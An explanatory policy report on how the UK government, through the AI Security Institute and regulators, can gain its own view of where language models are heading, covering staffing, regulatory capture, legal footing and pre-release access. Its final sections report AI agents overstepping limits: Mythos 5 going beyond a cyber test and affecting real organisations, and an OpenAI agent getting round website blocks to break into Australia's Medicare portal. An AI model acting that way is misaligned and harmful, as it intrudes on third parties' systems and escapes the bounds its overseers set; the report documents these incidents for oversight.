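# How the UK Government can build its own understanding of where large language models are heading, and use it in regulation

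## Why a government needs its own view of where language models are heading

A large language model (LLM) is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs are now the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The most capable LLMs are built by a handful of companies, mostly in the United States, that know far more than any government about what their next models will do. Since 2023 the British government has been trying to narrow that gap by testing models itself and trying to anticipate how they may develop. It wants more reliable evidence than company statements when it decides whether and how to regulate.

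### Models and their trajectories

Developers build an LLM by collecting text, much of it copied from websites by automated programs, and using it to train a model. Training adjusts the many numbers that determine the model's behaviour, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, better-chosen data to suit particular tasks. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, notes that nobody can always trace how a given input led to a given output, and that larger training inputs do not improve problem-solving at a predictable rate, so a jump in ability may surprise even the model's developers.

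The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its first hearing on large language models (LLMs) in September 2023. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, cautioned that people expect a digital computer to be right because it runs on logic. But an LLM reconstructs patterns in human writing, which is also where its mistakes come from. Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, added that it can be "a bit of a trap" to think these models are useful only for language. Researchers had already used them to operate other software and to model proteins.

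Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute means the computing operations used to train or run a model, and the hardware that performs them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Lords used the looser term "open access" for much the same thing. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model because it keeps the weights, but it cannot do this with an open model after release. Google DeepMind told the Lords that once a model is out, "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible".

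A trajectory is the path of one family of models, or of the whole field, over time. Capability gets the most attention, but cost, access and adoption follow their own paths, which can diverge. Hogarth told the Lords that the compute available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade (the committee's report, relying on a government paper, says 55 million). Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British-based developer of open models, put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $100 million. Yet compute was also getting cheaper. Hogarth reckoned that there were now more than a hundred models on the scale of GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, where there had once been only one. On adoption, Lawrence wondered how a car-parts manufacturer in Rotherham would get access to the technology. These differences matter to a regulator because a rule that binds three or four firms may be enough while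 only three or four can build a dangerous model, but it stops being enough once a hundred can.

### Why company knowledge is not enough

Officials who cannot test language models themselves can only weigh one party's claims against another's. The Lords committee wrote that the revolution in frontier AI "will take place outside Government", and ministers already ask the companies what is coming. When the committee asked, the answers followed the witnesses' business models fairly closely. Microsoft and Google said that they supported openness in general, but that powerful open LLMs carried security risks serious enough to call for more guardrails. Stability AI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, emphasised competition and the improvements that outside developers make. The direction of the technology was also in dispute. Hogarth expected growing quantities of compute to drive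 progress, while Brooks thought that talk of an arms race for ever larger models overlooked a wave of innovation among small firms and independent developers. Each may have been right about part of the field.

The committee saw this as a route to regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to suit the firms they regulate. Lobbying is the familiar form, but capture can also happen more innocently, when officials lack technical knowledge and rely on a small group of private experts to tell them what a sensible standard would be. A government with its own testers can check what it is told, though it still depends on the companies for access to their models and will probably recruit some of its testers from them.

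Time is also a concern. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, compared LLMs with fertility treatment and told the Lords, "We do not have 12 years." That was the gap between the first successful in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, long enough for an expert inquiry and a considered law.

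The committee described balancing innovation and risk, with limited foresight of where the market is going, as a "Goldilocks" problem. It gave one historical example of regulating too strictly too early and one of regulating too late. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of the new self-propelled vehicles with a red flag. Seat belts date from 1885, but drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. The first example is a failure of foresight and supports the committee's point well. The second fits less well, because officials knew for years that belts saved lives before Parliament acted, so knowing where a technology is heading is not enough to produce a rule.

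Rules also do little without people who understand what they are regulating. In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), illustrated this with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect the children who worked in them, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan conceded that this was far too few, but concluded that protection requires institutions with expertise as well as statutes.

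### The "intelligence blind spot"

The Lords inquiry ran from July 2023 and took evidence from 41 expert witnesses. Its most important finding for this report was that a catastrophe involving a language model was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. The committee illustrated catastrophic risk with a threshold of more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in financial damage. It thought a model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, power far more destructive cyber tools, or fail suddenly after engineers had connected it to the power or water supply.

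On 28 November 2023, four weeks after Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whether governments should have indicators that a catastrophic risk from AI is getting closer, as they do for pandemics. "We cannot have those yet," McLean replied, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She said that "an engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk" was missing.

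McLean, who has a background in infectious disease, compared the problem to swine flu. She could describe in detail what would have to happen for the previous day's case to turn into a pandemic, and knowing those steps makes it possible to watch for each one as a warning. Nobody had written down the steps leading to the worst AI outcomes, so nobody could say which measurement would show that the first had occurred. McLean expected the new AI Safety Institute to supply both the descriptions and the measurements. She also complained that the field had no tradition of reproducing experiments, without which measurements are of little use.

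McLean made this admission about a limited area, but she thought the government was in a good position to identify risks and had better measures for some nearer-term ones, such as disinformation. Other witnesses supported her account of the gap. OpenAI described science-based measurement of the risks of frontier systems as "still nascent". John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find a sudden fault quickly, but that nobody could yet analyse an LLM in that way. The committee noted that the bug behind the 2014 British air traffic control failure took 45 minutes to find.

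The committee concluded that there were no warning indicators for a rapid, uncontrollable and catastrophic escalation of capabilities. It saw "no cause for panic", but said this "intelligence blind spot" needed immediate attention. It wanted the AI Safety Institute first to identify the technical routes by which a model could cause a catastrophe and the signs that would warn of one, and to publish the results. It then wanted plans for mitigation and options for encouraging developers to build systems that are safe by design. The work suited the Institute, whose founding mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI.

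The finding carries more weight because the committee was hardly alarmist. In the same report, it told ministers that they had shifted too far towards a narrow, high-stakes view of AI safety, and it called wider fears for human survival exaggerated. It also wanted mandatory tests for the riskiest models.

### What the government answered

Donelan (2024), the reply Michelle Donelan sent as Science Secretary on 17 April, accepted that LLMs would change the world about as much as the internet had. It gave a single response to fourteen of the committee's findings and recommendations on risk. In that response, Donelan said the government had a Central AI Risk Function, which identified and assessed AI risks across departments and kept an AI Risk Register. The Institute was building the capacity to evaluate models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society, and an international scientific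 report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was forthcoming. She did not commit there to publishing an assessment of pathways or a set of warning indicators.

Donelan's offer was useful, but it addressed a different, though related, question. A risk register, as McLean had described an earlier one to the Lords, lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be and, vaguely, how likely it is. A minister cannot learn from it that one of those risks is now closer than it was in the spring. Evaluations come closer to showing this, because repeating a test on successive models gives a series of results, but someone still has to decide beforehand which results would be alarming.

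Stowell (2024), the response from the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, was sent on 2 May, the day the government's reply appeared. It pressed Donelan on copyright, competition and regulatory capture but did not mention the indicators. Donelan (2024), a further letter dated 16 May, did not mention them either. It said that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", though it would inform regulation. The indicators came up again in November 2024, when the House of Lords debated the report under a new Labour government. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell welcomed progress on the risk register and said that the country still needed better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure, especially as AI systems learned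 to act on their own.

In the April 2024 reply, Donelan said the government would not "rush to regulate" while it did not fully understand the risks or the remedies, but accepted that every country would need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured". There is a decent argument for understanding the risks first, because a law drafted in ignorance may burden the wrong firms or miss the danger, and Parliament does not easily find time to correct it. But the argument holds only if someone is studying the risks and there is some way to tell when they have learned enough. Without agreed indicators, no one can test whether understanding has "matured", and a government can wait indefinitely in good faith. Speaking in October 2026, Narayan was readier to legislate, "wherever necessary", but also said that everything begins with understanding "what we are in fact dealing with".

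### Who does what in December 2026

Donelan's old department no longer exists. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists where its work went. AI strategy and the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The list has no separate entry for the Central AI Risk Function. These are the bodies that now matter most:

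- The AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now part of the Cabinet Office, tests frontier models and has, by Narayan's count, over a hundred technical experts.
- The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the Chief Scientific Adviser's office, produces the official AI scenarios; it is operationally independent and belongs for administrative purposes to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
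- The AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, as the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) explains.
- The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet.
- The National Cyber Security Centre is, as ministers told the UK Parliament, the national technical authority for cyber security, including that of AI.
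- The sector regulators, among them Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, apply existing law in their own fields, and a minister said in January 2026, in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, that AISI's findings would inform them.

The reorganisation brought the testers closer to the Prime Minister, to whom the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly on 29 November. It also put them in the same office as a Taskforce whose stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. Vallance knows the Lords' complaint at first hand because he answered the 2024 debate as a minister (Hansard). The work has also become more urgent. In October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, and that AISI and the National Cyber Security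 Centre were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

### From staff to decisions

For any of these bodies to see where LLMs are going, several steps have to work in sequence. The government needs staff who can tell a good experiment from a bad one, and those staff need access to the models, preferably before public release, so that they can test them. One round of tests covers one model at one time, so someone has to repeat the tests to measure the trend. Trends can't show what will happen when the future depends on choices nobody has made yet, so officials try out policies against scenarios, which are plausible accounts of different futures. Scenarios then suggest which indicators to watch and what level should trigger action. Finally, a minister or regulator decides whether to act, and may have other reasons for acting or holding back. A weakness in an early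 step affects all the later ones. The Lords found that the indicators were missing, but McLean's explanation traced the problem to testing, which was not yet advanced enough as a science to describe how a catastrophe would unfold.

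## Staff, pay and independence

The UK government used to get advice from the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that met quarterly, but ministers disbanded it in 2023. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the council's advice had been valuable, but that with quarterly meetings officials were always preparing for the next one or responding to the last. He preferred a pool of experts whom officials could consult as needed. For frontier models, the government went further and hired its own researchers.

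### From taskforce to institute

The first of them joined a taskforce led from June 2023 by Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce, then in November the AI Safety Institute, and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's timeline of those early months, the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first eleven weeks, along with an advisory board from national security and machine learning. By the end of October it had hired senior people from OpenAI and tripled its research capacity. Another 23 researchers had joined by February 2024, and by May the technical team had more than 30 people. In October 2026 Narayan counted a hundred or more technical experts, roughly three times as many.

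AISI describes itself as "a startup in government". It offered recruits a small team that included senior people from the leading laboratories, plenty of computing power and priority access to the best models, which few universities could match. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire there. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, later published an article on why he had joined and why other technical people should. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists policy specialists and operations staff among a growing team. AISI needs these staff to get its results to decision-makers.

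The name changed again in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security". Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added in a written statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias, questions that other parts of his department dealt with.

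Kyle presented this as what the team had always done, which is only partly right. In November 2023 an official, Sam Cannicott, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the institute would evaluate harms to society, including manipulation and loss of trust, and would need ethicists to do so. The research also narrowed less than the name did. At the end of 2025 Beaumont still listed a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and a partnership with Google DeepMind that covered AI's effects on economic activity.

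Critics worried more about who AISI was now working with. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, at a time when the big developers were moving into that market themselves. The objection has some force, because a body that helps the armed forces adopt a technology has a reason to find it usable. But testing for weapons and cyber risks requires people with security clearance and access to secrets, so AISI could hardly do that work without close ties to the security services.

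### Budget, pay and departures

In November 2023 Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the new institute would have about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all, provided that it kept showing its value. Baroness Harding of Winscombe had put the figure at about £100 million a year. He said most of the money would go on people, both staff and outside experts, and the rest on compute and a highly secure place to work. When Harding asked for the split between people and compute, Camrose offered to send a breakdown in writing.

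The next large sum came in October 2026, in a package that HM Treasury presented in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) as a way to spread the benefits of AI, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. Ingham (2026) reports in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that AISI's share was £120 million. That is almost two years' spending at Camrose's rate, but the size of the increase depends on how many years the money has to last. AISI also gives grants to outside researchers, which it puts at more than £15 million, and so can draw on expertise without having to employ it.

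Pay is AISI's obvious weakness. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government despite offering lower salaries than the private sector. It calls the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warns against overstretching them with new missions, such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. Lower salaries presumably select for people who care about the work, which is useful in a safety body, but they also mean that any of these staff can earn more by leaving. A few years of testing the best models for the government must make them attractive to the companies that build those models.

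For that reason, a turnover rate would be more informative than a headcount. A team of a hundred that replaced itself every eighteen months would never build up much experience. Outsiders can see only the departures at the top, and there have been several. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in December 2025 that he had joined only a few months earlier, and in early 2026 he was interim director of the AI Security Institute. By September MPs were addressing their letters to Henry de Zoete as director. When the institute wrote to the Prime Minister at the end of November, de Zoete shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

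Jade Leung's departure from her full-time posts probably matters more. She had been Chief Technology Officer since 2024 and was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She would then become vice-chair, advise the AI Taskforce on security and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government can still get her advice, but it has lost the full-time technical leader who helped to build the research programme. Burnikell provides some continuity. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran AISI's research and evaluation teams. He came to AI from programmes such as the Covid-19 Taskforce and the resettlement of Ukrainian refugees, so he learned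 the subject inside government.

### Expertise in the sector regulators

AISI studies what frontier models can do. Whether a bank's model treats borrowers fairly, or a diagnostic tool misreads a scan, is a matter for the sector regulators, and the British approach depends on some 90 of them. In the winter of 2023–24 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked ten how many specialists they had. Their answers, in full-time equivalents, were:

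| Regulator | Data and technical staff | AI governance specialists | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts | 0, though more than 20 staff contributed to related work | Recruiting |
| Information Commissioner's Office | No figure | 9 | Under review |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 data scientists | 0 | Wanted data scientists but lacked funds |
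| Competition and Markets Authority | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 0 | 11 more specialists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 data scientists | 1.5 | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology roles |
| Ofqual (examinations) | "A range of data experts" | 0 | Under review |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 82 data scientists | 1.5 | None |
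| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 data scientists, 3 in an AI lab | No figure | None |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 3 data scientists | 0 | Under review |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 5 data scientists | 0 | 2 data scientists |

The larger numbers slightly overstate the regulators' expertise in language models. Most of the Bank's 82 data scientists worked on monetary policy or in its prudential arm, and someone who models inflation can't necessarily audit a language model. Several regulators told the committee that they lacked the expertise for technical audits, and some also lacked the power to demand information from developers. The medicines regulator reported that demand was outgrowing its capacity. The equality regulator was worst placed, with no specialists and too little money to take cases to court, although the committee expected it to face mounting problems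 with biased systems. A year later, Kyle said that bias was outside AISI's remit.

The Bishop of Leeds told Camrose that the regulators who gave evidence in person were confident they could deal with whatever was coming, even though they said they had no idea what it was.

To address this, the government's White Paper of March 2023 proposed "central functions" inside government that would watch for new developments, assess risks that cut across sectors, and help regulators apply the same principles consistently. Eight months later, Ofcom's director of strategy could not tell the committee what form this help would take. The department eventually reported that the central functions had 23 staff to support about 90 regulators. Ten evaluated risks, and 13 handled analysis, coordination with regulators and delivery. When Baroness Harding asked for the risk team's budget, the official in charge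 of AI regulation did not know it. The committee judged the pace inadequate.

Since then ministers have mostly offered assurances. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament that departments were supporting regulators "on their AI capability needs". In April 2026 Narayan repeated, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government had committed to improving regulators' capabilities. Neither said whether, for example, the equality regulator had hired its first data scientist. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written between the Lords' survey and those two answers, concluded that many regulators still lacked resources, powers and technical expertise. The Lords' count is now almost three years old, and models have changed far more since then than regulators' recruitment plans would have allowed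 for. A new survey with the same questions would be cheap and would show ministers whether the regulators they rely on can use AISI's findings.

### Hiring from the industry one may have to regulate

The people who understand frontier models best have usually built them. Cannicott admitted in 2023 that the ability to evaluate such models "really only sits in the hands of industry", and AISI's early recruits came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Regulatory capture, which worried the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, can begin with this reliance on industry for expertise and staff, even without lobbying.

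Officials who need to define an adequate safety test will look at existing tests, most of which come from the largest developers. A standard based on them may be reasonable, yet only a large developer may be able to afford to meet it. Staff who move between government and industry also bring friendships, sometimes shares, and perhaps hopes of a future job. The influence of these ties and of existing tests is hard to detect because each judgement, taken separately, looks like expertise.

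Recruiting from a narrow pool also affects which dangers a team thinks are important. Some witnesses told the Lords that talk of catastrophe came largely from the people building the models and drew attention away from copyright, bias and unreliable answers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned that "speculative claims of AI risk" could help large companies to form a protected cartel. An investor in technology companies has its own reasons to dislike regulation, and the catastrophic risks may be real regardless of who first described them. But *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disputes among specialists over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A team hired from three or four laboratories could easily mistake the consensus in those laboratories for a consensus across the field.

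Dependence on the companies has grown since the Lords reported. Beaumont's list of AISI's achievements in 2025 included the Google DeepMind partnership, which involves shared data and joint publications, and closer collaboration with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic would together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new government biosecurity laboratory, which is more than AISI received in the same package. The laboratory is a separate project and may well make the country safer, but a government would find it harder to confront two companies that were helping to pay for its biological defences.

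#### Conflict rules

Hogarth's appointment tested the rules on conflicts of interest because he and his investment platform had invested heavily in businesses connected with the field he was to oversee. The department announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy and praised him for accepting a financial loss. It complained that the department had set no deadline for publicly confirming the sales and had published too little about the other arrangements. It asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

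The question came up again in September 2026, when the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). It asked about Matt Clifford, who had a role with Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. ARIA does not test models for the government, but ministers trust only a small pool of people on AI, and the same people are likely to keep taking roles in both government and AI companies.

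#### Published methods and outside challenge

Publication is a better safeguard against the subtler kind of capture, because outsiders can then check the work whatever they think of the people who did it. AISI has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other governments and independent testers already use. In June 2026 it also began to publish parts of the research tools behind its tests. However, Whittaker's *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published* points out that AISI cannot publish the full details of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. The tests on weapons, where a mistaken result would matter most, are therefore likely to be the hardest for outsiders to check.

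The Lords also suggested appointing critics to attack a policy before the government adopts it, measuring the policy's effect on competition, training officials in the technology and consulting publicly on technical standards. When the committee asked Camrose how he meant to avoid capture, he talked about helping new companies to enter the market, through skills, compute and public trust. This would help competition, but a minister would still not know whether his own advisers had begun to share OpenAI's outlook.

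Former employees can provide some of that challenge, since they know the laboratories from inside and no longer answer to them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how, on 13 October 2026, MPs heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, then put that evidence directly to the companies. Such witnesses have motives too, and they take a personal risk by speaking. A month later, the committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in British AI law.

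The usual reply to these concerns is that without recruits from industry, the government would have no expertise to protect from capture. This is largely right. Hogarth and McLean both told the Lords that the state needed closer links with industry, including exchanges of staff, and the committee agreed. A government that refused to hire from the laboratories would end up relying on what they chose to publish. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes many governments as being in roughly that position, short of technical understanding and dependent on the companies to regulate themselves. But while this justifies hiring from industry, it does not justify failing to disclose what recruits own, letting them join a developer the month after testing its model, or recruiting so few people from universities and from among the industry's critics.

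### A basis in law

Ministers created AISI by their own decision and could close it the same way. In 2023 they disbanded the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Putting AISI "on a statutory footing" could mean that Parliament guarantees its existence, that ministers stop directing its work, or that it gains powers over companies. A law could do any one of these without the others, and people who argue about the idea often mean different ones.

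Labour ministers once supported giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) a statutory footing. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, written when AISI was still the Safety Institute, reported a promise to do this and to consult on legislation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cited press reports that the bill would make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. By July 2025 the government was less definite. Asked whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use, and neither confirmed the plan nor dropped it. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same answer to a question about binding regulatory functions for AISI, and stressed its commitment to research.

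The strongest reason for independence is that the same people currently assess the risks of AI and promote its use. Leung was AISI's chief technologist while also advising the Prime Minister. When she stepped down, Narayan thanked her in a statement published by the Cabinet Office for building AISI, and for her part in a Ukrainian AI deal and in setting up AI Growth Zones. Nothing suggests that this affected a test result. But a finding that a popular model was dangerous would be awkward for a government that wanted everyone to use it, and AISI would currently have to report that finding to its own employer. A statute could protect AISI's right to publish such findings.

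It could also make AISI answer to Parliament. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee wanted AISI's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and work. This may only have been poor administration in a busy office, but a legal duty to report to Parliament each year would make such problems harder to repeat.

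Against this, Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official then responsible for AI regulation, told the Lords in 2023 that without a statute AISI could "crack on with things right now". That was a good argument when AISI was a month old, but it is weaker three years later. A more lasting worry is that companies may show less to a tester that can punish them, and that researchers who came to run experiments may not want to become inspectors. Moving AISI further from ministers could also weaken its access to the Prime Minister, to whom it can currently write directly. Some opponents are objecting to a different proposal. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, argued in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) that existing regulators should apply common principles and that there should be no single AI regulator. His position is compatible with a research institute chartered by Parliament.

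The argument became more pointed in October 2026, when the magazine *The House* asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but considers its position delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. The doubts were more about its authority than its science. In September AISI had lost early access to American models for 17 days, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November that it had no legal power to demand access. They thought AISI should put less weight on testing before release, and use its staff to set requirements for British testing firms and to study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They wrote that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate for it to set those requirements.

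The same month, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a different view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report called AISI's work invaluable and credited it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, both of which it wanted the government to protect and strengthen. But it said goodwill could not guarantee that companies would share a model before release, or that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about the model's safety. The committee wanted statutory powers of access and independent checks on companies' safety claims, with decisions about acceptable risk left to a government accountable to Parliament.

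Under that division of labour, AISI would need secure funding, freedom to publish findings that ministers dislike, and firm rules about the jobs its staff held before joining and can take after leaving, but it would not need to become a regulator. Parliament could provide all three in a short bill, though salaries would still be a matter for the Treasury.

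## Getting access to models and information from developers

AISI's experts can study only what companies agree to show them. Legal powers of access to unreleased models would help, but a government also needs training schedules, safety logs and research records to judge where LLMs are heading. Developers keep these on their own servers, mostly in the United States.

### What outsiders cannot see

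At a minimum, officials would want the following:

| Information | Who holds it | How a government can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The developer | Pre-release access, by agreement or by law |
| Training plans and compute | The developer; in part, chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Private briefings, a duty to report large training runs, monitoring of data centres |
| Safeguards | The developer | Tests with the safeguards on and off, internal risk reports, inspection |
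| Incidents | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Voluntary notice, a duty to report, whistleblowers |
| AI's share of the developer's own research | The developer | Internal figures, interviews with staff, outside evaluators with access to both |

A company's best model may be one it has not announced. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an internal-only system, identified only as "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than the company's Claude Mythos 5. Officials who studied only released models would have missed it.

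Officials can use developers' training plans to see what is coming before there is a model to test. Compute is the easiest part of these plans to observe, since Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But only the developer, and perhaps the data centre's owner, knows what the chips are being used for. Compute figures also become less useful to officials each year. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually.

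A developer may not know about every failure in its safeguards or every incident involving its models. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights Anthropic's admission that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of model tests, which found three cases in which a model had got into somebody's real computer system. A fourth came to light in August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

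The share of a developer's research that AI now does is probably the hardest of these to judge from outside. It may also matter most for where models are heading, because models that speed up research bring the next models sooner. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. The report has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation, but not for automated research, so readers mostly have to rely on Google's own assessment of it.

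### How pre-release access works

Pre-release access lets a government test a model before the public can use it. In Britain it starts with an agreement between the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a developer. AISI calls its latest research agreement with Google DeepMind a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what the parties intend and is normally not legally binding.

The developer then supplies the model, sometimes with protections removed. Testers may want a version with safeguards, to check whether they hold, and one without, to see what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its protections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.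 AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations.

AISI gives its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to change the model. After the Mythos 5 test it also informed the public, publishing an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October Anthropic published its own analysis of the transcripts, and AISI released an independent report alongside it. Outsiders could therefore compare two accounts of the same events, which is rarely possible with claims about AI safety. AISI also deserves credit for disclosing an incident that its own set-up had contributed to.

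Much else stays confidential. AISI does not publish the details of its most sensitive tests, and companies don't want rivals to learn about models they haven't launched. So Parliament often won't be able to tell whether AISI asked a company to change a model before release, or whether the company did so.

AISI had no early access to American models for 17 days in September, which showed the weakness of this arrangement. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). This work included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan could now name one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

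Google had first released Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, and had said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Narayan did not tell MPs when AISI had received the model or on what terms. Britain had kept its access, but only with royal hospitality and the involvement of a foreign government. Nothing in the statement suggested that ministers could avoid repeating this effort for the next generation of models.

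### The Medicare portal

Pre-release access helps with models that a company is preparing to launch. It would not have helped with the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, because OpenAI was running that agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have.

Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister of Australia, said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicine. When websites blocked its requests, the agent looked for ways around the blocks. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said there was no evidence that this had affected any individual.

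Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. It happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

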